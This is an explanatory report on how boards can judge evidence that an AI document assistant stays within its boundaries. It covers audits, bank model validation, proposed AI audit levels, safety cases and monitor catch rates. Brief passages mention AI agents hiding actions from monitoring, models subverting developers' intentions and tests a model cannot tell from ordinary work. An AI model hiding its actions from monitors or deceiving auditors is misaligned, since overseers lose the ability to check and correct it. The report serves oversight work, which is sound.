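| SOC 2 Type 1 | The description and design of the controls on one date | An independent accountant | That the controls work from day to day |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A sample of the controls' operation over a period | An independent accountant | That they worked on other days, or will work next month |
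| Limited assurance | Less evidence, much of it from questions and comparisons | An independent practitioner | That a fuller examination would find nothing |
| Reasonable assurance | Enough evidence for a positive opinion | An independent practitioner | Certainty, or the absence of fraud |

NIST describes a penetration test as a way to find weaknesses, or to determine how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints" such as time, resources and skills. A failed attack can support a similar claim, that the system resisted a certain amount of effort. In NIST's standard method, the testers start by analysing the system with full knowledge of it, so attackers who did not know about the recipient check would be running a weaker test.

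In a control assessment, the assessor determines whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The recipient check could pass the first two tests and fail the third if its permitted addresses included a mailing list with outside subscribers.

Under CA-7, NIST's control for continuous monitoring, each organisation decides what to measure, who receives the results and what happens when they are bad. It also decides how often to measure, and NIST asks only that this be often enough to support decisions about risk. A supplier who claims to follow CA-7 could therefore be checking a control every hour or every year, so the customer should ask how often the supplier checks.

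The catalogue also separates the assessor from the senior official who reads the results, explicitly accepts the remaining risk and authorises the system to operate. Assessors may be employees, but independent ones can't assess their own work or act as advocates for the system. The organisation may reuse old results only to the extent that they are still valid, and a change of model tends to make them invalid.

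FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, a page from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has the current wording of these entries. FedRAMP classes penetration testing as part of vulnerability detection. It adds other rules for continuous monitoring, including one on notification of significant changes.

Two optional parts of NIST's catalogue suit AI systems particularly well. An organisation can keep its logs on a physically separate system, so that whoever compromises the audited system doesn't also control the logs. It can also run unannounced assessments, so that people can't prepare for them. The equivalent for a language model is a test it can't distinguish from ordinary work, which is much harder to arrange than an unannounced visit.

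### One date or a whole year

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an opinion as of a specified date, while a Type 2 report usually covers six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). A Type 2 auditor does fieldwork on a sample of days across the period, according to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice. A Type 1 auditor could read the recipient check's code and confirm that it was installed on 1 March. A Type 2 auditor would also look for days when somebody had switched it off.

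The customer receives details of the audit as well as the verdict. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), a model document from the American accountants' institute, contains management's assertion, a description of the system, the auditor's report, and the tests of controls with their results. The tests are probably the most useful part for someone deciding whether to trust the assistant, since they show what the auditor looked at.

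The scope of a SOC 2 report can be narrower than a customer expects. The Journal of Accountancy lists five categories that an examination may cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers security, availability and confidentiality for an AI-based product in the year to 30 September 2024. It does not cover processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately. A clean opinion with that scope would give a customer little evidence about whether the product's answers were right. The report would also have given a customer reading it in June 2025 no evidence about the previous eight months.

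### How sure the auditor claims to be

A practitioner who gives reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, for example that the company's account of its controls is correct in all material respects. Under the standard, this is a high but not absolute level of assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. That conclusion can be true because the controls are good or because the practitioner checked very little, so readers need the list of procedures to judge how much evidence it provides.

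Neither opinion gives a statistical bound, because "reasonable" doesn't mean 95% confidence and "material" leaves the auditor to judge which errors matter. If the company wants an opinion on whether the assistant causes no more than one violation a day, it has to state that limit in the claim it asks the practitioner to examine.

People often think an auditor's opinion promises more than it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, discusses this "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors have a more modest job. It also cites Enron and Wirecard as auditing failures and warns about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. A firm that hopes to audit the document assistant again next year has some reason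 to be lenient this year, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

### How banks validate models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. In 2011 American supervisors issued SR 11-7, which is guidance on the risks of these models. The deposit insurer's version, FDIC (2024), lists three core elements of validation.

The first element is conceptual soundness. Validators review how the developers chose the method, the data and the assumptions, and check whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They may also change an input slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. The second element, ongoing monitoring, includes checking that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. It also includes benchmarking, which compares the model's estimates with those from another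 source.

The third is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicts that 1% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years. If 140 default, the model is probably wrong, or a recession has made many borrowers default together, and the bank couldn't have learned either from its original tests.

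The validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and they need the competence and authority to challenge its developers. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" in its 2011 letter. Under the guidance, banks should review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. If validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed.

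The FDIC also warns about feedback from users, who are less likely to object to a wrong result that benefits them. The same problem arises when an employee receives a confidential file by mistake and keeps quiet about it.

### The guidance that left out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope, so a bank that scores borrowers with a conventional neural network can still use the guidance.

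Little in the guidance would apply directly to a bank that ran the document assistant. The assistant's model falls under the exclusion, and the supervisors define a "model" as something that produces quantitative estimates, whereas the assistant might produce a summary of a brochure. They also exclude deterministic rule-based software, so the recipient check is outside the scope too. According to the footnote, the supervisors still expect the bank to decide, through its general risk management, which controls are suitable for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

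The new text is also looser than the old one. It keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, but replaces the annual minimum for validation with a frequency that depends on the model and its use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model or watches it more closely. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, as the national bank regulator's bulletin, OCC (2026), repeats, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG (2026). Until they publish something further, American bank supervisors have only this text, which has no specific guidance on what would count as validating such a system.

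The old framework might still serve as a starting point, but its three elements don't carry over equally well. Monitoring does, since a company can track the assistant's inputs, settings and violations much as a bank tracks a credit model. Conceptual soundness is harder to apply, because a validator can ask why income should predict repayment, but nobody can give a similar account of why a model with billions of weights won't produce legal advice. The revised guidance allows benchmarking or measures of interpretability where theory doesn't help much. For the assistant, it is probably more useful to ask about the design around the model.

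Outcomes analysis depends on later events that show whether a prediction was right, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient develops sepsis. No later event shows whether an AI system's answer about notice periods was legal advice. A lawyer has to read the answer and decide, so the company must pay for a legal review of each answer it wants to include in the analysis.

### Four levels for auditing AI developers

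Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of the most advanced AI systems as of December 2025. They found that the assessments were one-off "snapshots" rather than continuous, and that companies often updated systems without giving assessors access to reassess them. Most assessors had no more access than an ordinary customer. Assessments concentrated on models and seldom covered the controls around them or how the developer made decisions.

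The group proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access means auditors can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights, and grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can be confident about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | There are no glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true |
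| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | The areas examined match the company's claims, if they are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light |
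| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several teams; tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Even a well-resourced attempt to deceive the auditors would probably fail |

A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that in three weeks the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This has the same form and weakness as a limited-assurance opinion. At AAL-2 the auditors could make a positive statement, for example that they had reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

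Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty.

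The levels are a proposal, and several of the people who proposed them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably get some of the auditing work. The scheme is still useful because it requires auditors to state which assumptions remain untested. But it measures confidence mainly by access, time and the auditor's resistance to deception, and gives no violation rate for any level. An AAL-3 audit might establish that a developer hides nothing without showing whether its model gives legal advice once a day or once a year.

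The proposal also covers only developers, not companies that deploy somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues think, however, that an audit of a deploying company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The company with the document assistant could ask its supplier for an AAL-2 report, but it would still need its own evidence about permissions, recipients and German employment law.

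### When a correct finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead the reader. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as the whole. They describe four kinds, all of which could affect the document assistant.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose the personnel department is trying out a second copy of the company's assistant, with access to every employee's file. An excellent report on the main assistant wouldn't cover the second copy, but a director who hears that "the assistant passed its audit" may not know there are two.

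*Configuration drift* is a change in the settings around a model that makes an audit result outdated or incomplete. The weights can stay the same while somebody adds a tool, relaxes a filter or edits the standing instructions. The result is also misleading from the start if the auditor tested a trial installation that differs from the one employees use. A supplier's assurance that "the model hasn't changed" is therefore not enough to show that an audit result applies to the system in use.

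The third kind arises when components that are safe separately are unsafe together, as when the assistant works out the pay committee's decision from permitted files. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may do little harm inside strict controls, so a bad result for the model alone doesn't mean the system is unsafe.

*Boundary mismatch* means that a product is well protected but the property behind it is not. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer whose public interface is secure but whose model weights are easy to steal. For the company, the weak spot might be the assistant's own log. If the log contains every answer, including those about the merger, and sits in a folder that all the engineers can open, a thief has no reason to attack the assistant.

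To deal with drift, the group recommends matching the frequency of assessment to the speed of change. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed materially. Srivastava's register works in much the same way. Financial auditors have working thresholds for what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors haven't yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new certificate.

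### What the law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act also has separate provisions for a system's design and its later performance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives, and to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform in use, to check whether they still comply.

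These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. The document assistant probably isn't high-risk while it searches files and sends mail, but it could become high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants.

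Article 15 sets no maximum violation rate or minimum number of trials. For most systems in the listed areas, the provider also judges its own compliance before putting the system on the market. The law therefore requires evidence, in two forms that auditors would recognise, but does not specify how strong it must be.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits are familiar from financial accounts, which change according to rules the auditor knows. If an AI system gets a new model every month and auditors test only one version, the other eleven that year go untested. The scope of an audit under state law also matters. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, the category that includes breaking the rule against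 legal advice.

### Samples large enough for a learned system

Suppose an auditor preparing a Type 2 report on the assistant picks 25 days from the year and finds that the recipient check was running on all of them. By the zero-failure formula, the check could still have been off on about 11% of days, or some 40 days in the year. The auditor also has the change log and outage records, which show when somebody edited the check or it stopped running. Established audit practice applies to this kind of control almost unchanged.

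A change log cannot show whether the system followed the rule on legal advice between samples. If the auditor reads 60 answers from the year and finds no legal advice in them, the violation rate could still be 4.9%, or about 490 violations a day. If the model also changed every month, the auditor has read only five answers from each version, and the violation rate for any one version could be 45%. The audit opinion would then give the customer almost no evidence about the version in use when they read it.

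Small samples made sense for traditional accounting controls, such as a manager's signature on each large payment. There may be only a few hundred signatures a year, and an auditor who finds the manager careful in March has some reason to expect the same care in May. A learned system produces thousands of answers a day and may have changed by May. The auditor would need thousands of answers from each version, scored by a grader with a measured error rate.

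The bank supervisors' older rule on independence needs no such adjustment. Whoever scores those answers shouldn't have built the assistant, and shouldn't lose a bonus if it fails. The scorers also need enough authority to have the assistant switched off, because otherwise their findings can be ignored.

A certificate that lapses when its conditions change probably suits a changing system best, though for now the company would have to define those conditions itself. It could do so in advance, as in the FDA's change plans for medical devices. If the auditor signed separate opinions on legal advice and on the recipient check, a new model version would suspend only the first, until the new trials were finished. If the auditor signed a single opinion on "the assistant", a new version would force the auditor to withdraw it for both.

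## What evidence could a board reasonably accept?

The directors of the company with the document assistant won't read its code or transcripts. They decide whether to put the assistant into use, within what limits, and how much residual risk to accept, meaning the harm that remains possible with all the controls working. For a tool of this size, many boards would set the limits and leave the rest to an executive. Directors can also approve the assistant in part. If they doubt the permission lists for the merger files, they can deny the assistant access to those files and approve everything else.

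Directors need the residual risk stated as a figure or an event they can picture, such as "up to 16 answers a day may contain legal advice", because a rating of "low" gives them nothing to weigh. Before they see any results, they should also agree on the highest figure they would tolerate.

### What the law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have shaped much of the law on what directors must oversee. The leading case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments for patient referrals. When shareholders sued the directors, the Court of Chancery wrote in 1996 that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if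 they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

Few such suits succeed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived a motion to dismiss. It concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity from the responsible committee, but the judge found no bad faith. He also distinguished between letting a company break the law and failing to guard against a business risk. A leak of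 employees' pay records, which may break privacy law, is therefore more likely to expose directors to a Caremark claim than a leak of the price list.

None of these cases sets a standard of evidence. A board that received and discussed a quarterly count of passed tests would probably be safe from a Caremark claim, even if it could learn almost nothing from the count about whether the assistant stays within its boundaries.

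The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific, but it is guidance rather than law. *Government publishes Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, a summary by the trade association techUK, describes it as voluntary. Under the Code, directors should define how much risk the company will accept and require formal reports at least quarterly, with suitable metrics and an agreed tolerance for each. They should also make sure that risk assessments take account of recent or expected changes and that someone routinely assesses suppliers.

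Sixteen of the Code's 22 actions are for directors to "gain assurance" of something. The glossary defines this as obtaining and maintaining "confidence or verification" that systems, processes or controls are effective. But a director can be confident without verification, perhaps because the head of IT is confident, and the head of IT may be relying on the supplier.

Quarterly reports also leave long gaps in the board's oversight. Between meetings, the assistant answers about 900,000 requests and its model might change three times. The board's approval must therefore include conditions under which the assistant loses its permissions even if the directors have not yet met.

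### From evidence to a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to the known doubts. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a report containing the argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context, and note that aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also tie the argument to a given context. So a case for the assistant in the London office would need more work before it covered the German office.

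The claim for the e-mail rule might be that the assistant never sends e-mail to anyone outside the company. It holds if four statements are all true:

1. Every message from the assistant goes through the recipient check.
2. The check refuses any address that isn't on the approved list.
3. Every address on the list reaches only people inside the company.
4. The check and the list in use are the ones that the reviewers examined.

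Each statement needs its own evidence. Account settings can support the first statement by showing that only the check has access to the mail server. Reading the code and attempting forbidden calls can support the second. The third needs the subscriber lists, and the fourth needs a log of changes. Any doubts should be listed beside the evidence. For example, somebody may have connected a calendar tool that sends its own invitations, or a colleague may forward all his mail to a private account.

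With the argument written out, the directors can see where more testing would be wasted. Testing another million forbidden calls would add evidence for the second statement but none for the third. The directors can also see how doubts accumulate. If they are 95% sure of each of the four statements, they may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

### Arguments that find what they look for

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that careful work would have exposed the fire hazard. The people involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service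 was safe, so they mostly documented what they already believed.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways it could be dangerous.

This criticism applies to validation more than to testing, because validators start with a claim they hope to support. The usual response is to have a tester who had no part in writing the assurance case check it for errors in its reasoning and missing hazards. Each doubt stays on file until someone answers it in writing. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for assurance cases, call such doubts defeaters. Unanswered defeaters are awkward for the project team, so the board should see them in their original wording.

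Independent review is a sensible remedy, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. According to Haddon-Cave, that adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read the reports. A board should therefore ask what the reviewer objected to and what changed as a result. If a reviewer spent a month on the case and objected to nothing, the case may be excellent, but more likely the reviewer didn't try very hard.

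### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

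Several of the rules reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, address the bias that Leveson described. Someone other than the case's author looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

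The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only training, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all sit at one level of management. He considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following every one would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about enumerating the remaining risks, presumably because a list can include only risks that someone has thought of.

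OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in its internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

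OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. A committee of its foundation's board "may" oversee the resulting decisions, so it is unclear how often directors see one. In a later proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, but they leave open who would enforce this.

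On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors and says that these fulfil its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms and welcomes the agreements, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential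 information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The company with the document assistant could put similar terms in a much smaller contract. It could also copy the dissent report, the veto and the plan for pausing. A supplier's auditor and board committee are ways of obtaining evidence, but their existence doesn't show that the assistant's boundaries hold.

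### A one-page report on the document assistant

The figures in this example are invented. The board had agreed in September to tolerate at most 20 answers a day containing legal advice, and no retrievals or e-mails that violate the lists.

> This report to the board, dated 1 December 2026, covers release 5.1 of the document assistant. All tests ran in November on the configuration now in use, which handles 10,000 requests a day. Upper bounds are at 95% confidence.

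| | Documents | E-mail | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The search component never returns a file that the permission lists deny to the person asking | The e-mail tool never sends to an address missing from the approved list | In ordinary use, at most 20 answers a day contain legal advice, as our lawyers define it |
| Enforcing control | Permission check, before the model reads anything | Recipient check, between the model and the mail server | None that blocks every case; instructions and a filter reduce the number |
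| Test | Reviewer read all the code; 6,000 forced requests returned no forbidden file | Reviewer read all the code; 9,000 forced messages, none sent | Lawyers read answers to 3,000 randomly drawn requests and found one violation |
| Upper bound | 0.05% of forced requests of this kind | 0.03% of forced messages of this kind | 0.16% of answers, or 16 a day |
| Monitor's catch rate | At least 99% (300 of 300 planted cases); none where a list is wrong | At least 99% (300 of 300 planted cases) | 60% (300 of 500 planted cases), but 25% for subtle remarks |
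| Known doubts | 3 of 1,500 sampled list entries were out of date, so up to 0.5% may be | Internal mailing lists can gain outside subscribers | Lawyers disagree on borderline answers; no bound for users who try to get advice |
| Evidence expires | 1 June 2027, or on any change to the check, its accounts or the repositories | 1 June 2027, or on any change to the check, its list or the tools | 1 March 2027, or on any change to the model, instructions, filter or users |
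| Independent reviewer | Outside security firm | Outside security firm | Outside employment lawyers |
| Decision | Deploy, without merger and pay files until their owners have confirmed every name | Deploy; recheck subscribers weekly | Deploy until 1 March under the containment plan; not in Germany |

> Under the containment plan for legal advice, a program adds the legal department's number to every answer about a contract. A lawyer writes to the employee within two working days of each confirmed case. The head of legal switches off contract questions if the monitor stops or if reviewers confirm 100 cases in a month.

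The claims about documents and e-mail are firm because a reviewer has read every line of the short programs that enforce those limits. The small percentages in those columns are only a check on the reviewer, who may have missed a mistake in the code.

The claim is only that the search component never returns a file that the permission lists deny. If a list wrongly gives an employee access, the component will return the file and the monitor will pass it. The merger and pay files therefore stay out until their owners have checked every name. Checking a few dozen names takes little work, and a full check needs no upper bound on the error rate.

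The claim about legal advice only just passes. If the lawyers had found two violations instead of one, the upper bound would have been 21 a day, above the board's limit. Even at 16 a day, the directors would be accepting that there could be nearly 6,000 such answers a year, and they should see that figure too. They might reasonably accept it because an employee who gets a doubtful answer about notice periods also gets the lawyers' telephone number. They probably wouldn't accept the same rate for leaked pay records, because a letter two days later couldn't undo the harm.

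The figure of 100 confirmed cases comes from the board's limit and the monitor's weakest catch rate. The limit of twenty violations a day amounts to 600 in a 30-day month. If all of them were subtle remarks, the monitor would catch about a quarter, or 150. Acting at 100 leaves room for bad luck and for some error in the catch rate. A month like the trial, with one violation in 3,000 answers, would have about 100 violations. If the mix of violations resembled the planted one, about 60 would become confirmed cases, so contract questions would stay on.

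### Evidence to refuse

Some of what reaches a board looks like evidence about the assistant's boundaries and isn't. Directors should send these back:

- A count of tests passed, such as "4,200 out of 4,200". It doesn't identify the boundary under test or how anyone chose the tests, and the attacks might have failed without any control in place.
- A report with no date, no release number or no list of the settings tested. Sravish Sridhar, who heads a compliance vendor, writes in SC Media that a control that passed review last quarter "tells us nothing about whether it's operating today". That goes too far for a recipient check whose code and settings haven't changed, but without a date and a version nobody can tell whether they have.
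- A supplier's claim about the model alone. The supplier hasn't seen the company's permission lists. Sridhar adds that suppliers keep putting AI features into products that customers have already cleared, so even an old review of the whole product may describe something different.
- A month without alerts, if nobody has measured the monitor's catch rate.
- A certificate for the way the company manages AI, offered as proof about one system. As Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, explains, an audit can examine whether an organisation's management practices conform to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, or whether a particular model performs within approved limits. A company could pass the first kind of audit with a broken recipient check.
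- A repair that only the people who made it have confirmed, as with the fixes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified.
- One overall score for all three boundaries. An average could hide the fact that one of them has no enforcing control.

The board can't base a decision about the boundaries on this evidence, though engineers can still use it. A supplier's test results, for instance, may help them choose a model.

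### Is it just paperwork?

A safety case can become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod's did. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about risk instead of assuming safety. The page for the document assistant follows the same idea. Most of the effort goes into the work behind the page, such as the 50 hours of lawyers' time for the 3,000 answers, and the company would need to do that work to make any honest claim about legal advice.

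Directors can check whether the page matters by asking what they would do if one of its numbers were worse. A second violation in the legal trial would have stopped the launch of that function, and the out-of-date permissions were the reason the merger files were kept out. If no plausible result could change the decision, the objection is right and the company should stop producing the report. The same is probably true if several years of reports have never led anyone to restrict, delay or switch off anything.

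### Can directors judge it?

Most directors can't tell whether someone has read a program's code competently or whether planted violations resemble real ones. Similarly, they approve the company's accounts without recounting the inventory themselves. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care.

Directors can compare a claim with its evidence without knowing how to program. They can notice when someone claims that a system will never cross its boundaries but has tested only the model, or when the evidence has expired. They can ask who tried hardest to disprove the claim, what that person found, and what has changed since. Under the UK Code, directors should also take training to improve their understanding of cybersecurity.

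Legara acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with accounts. Financial auditors use methods that took decades to develop, whereas the methods for AI are still maturing and auditors' skills in the subject are uneven. A director therefore has less reason to trust an outside review of the assistant than an audit of the accounts. The choice of reviewer deserves more of the board's attention than the figures do. The directors, or their audit committee, should appoint the reviewer themselves and hear any objections from the reviewer without the project team in the room.

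If no competent reviewer is available, the board can still approve a more limited use of the assistant. It could let the assistant search only files that every employee may already read, with the e-mail tool switched off and contract questions sent to the legal department. The board would then need much less evidence, because the assistant would be unable to take most of the harmful actions.
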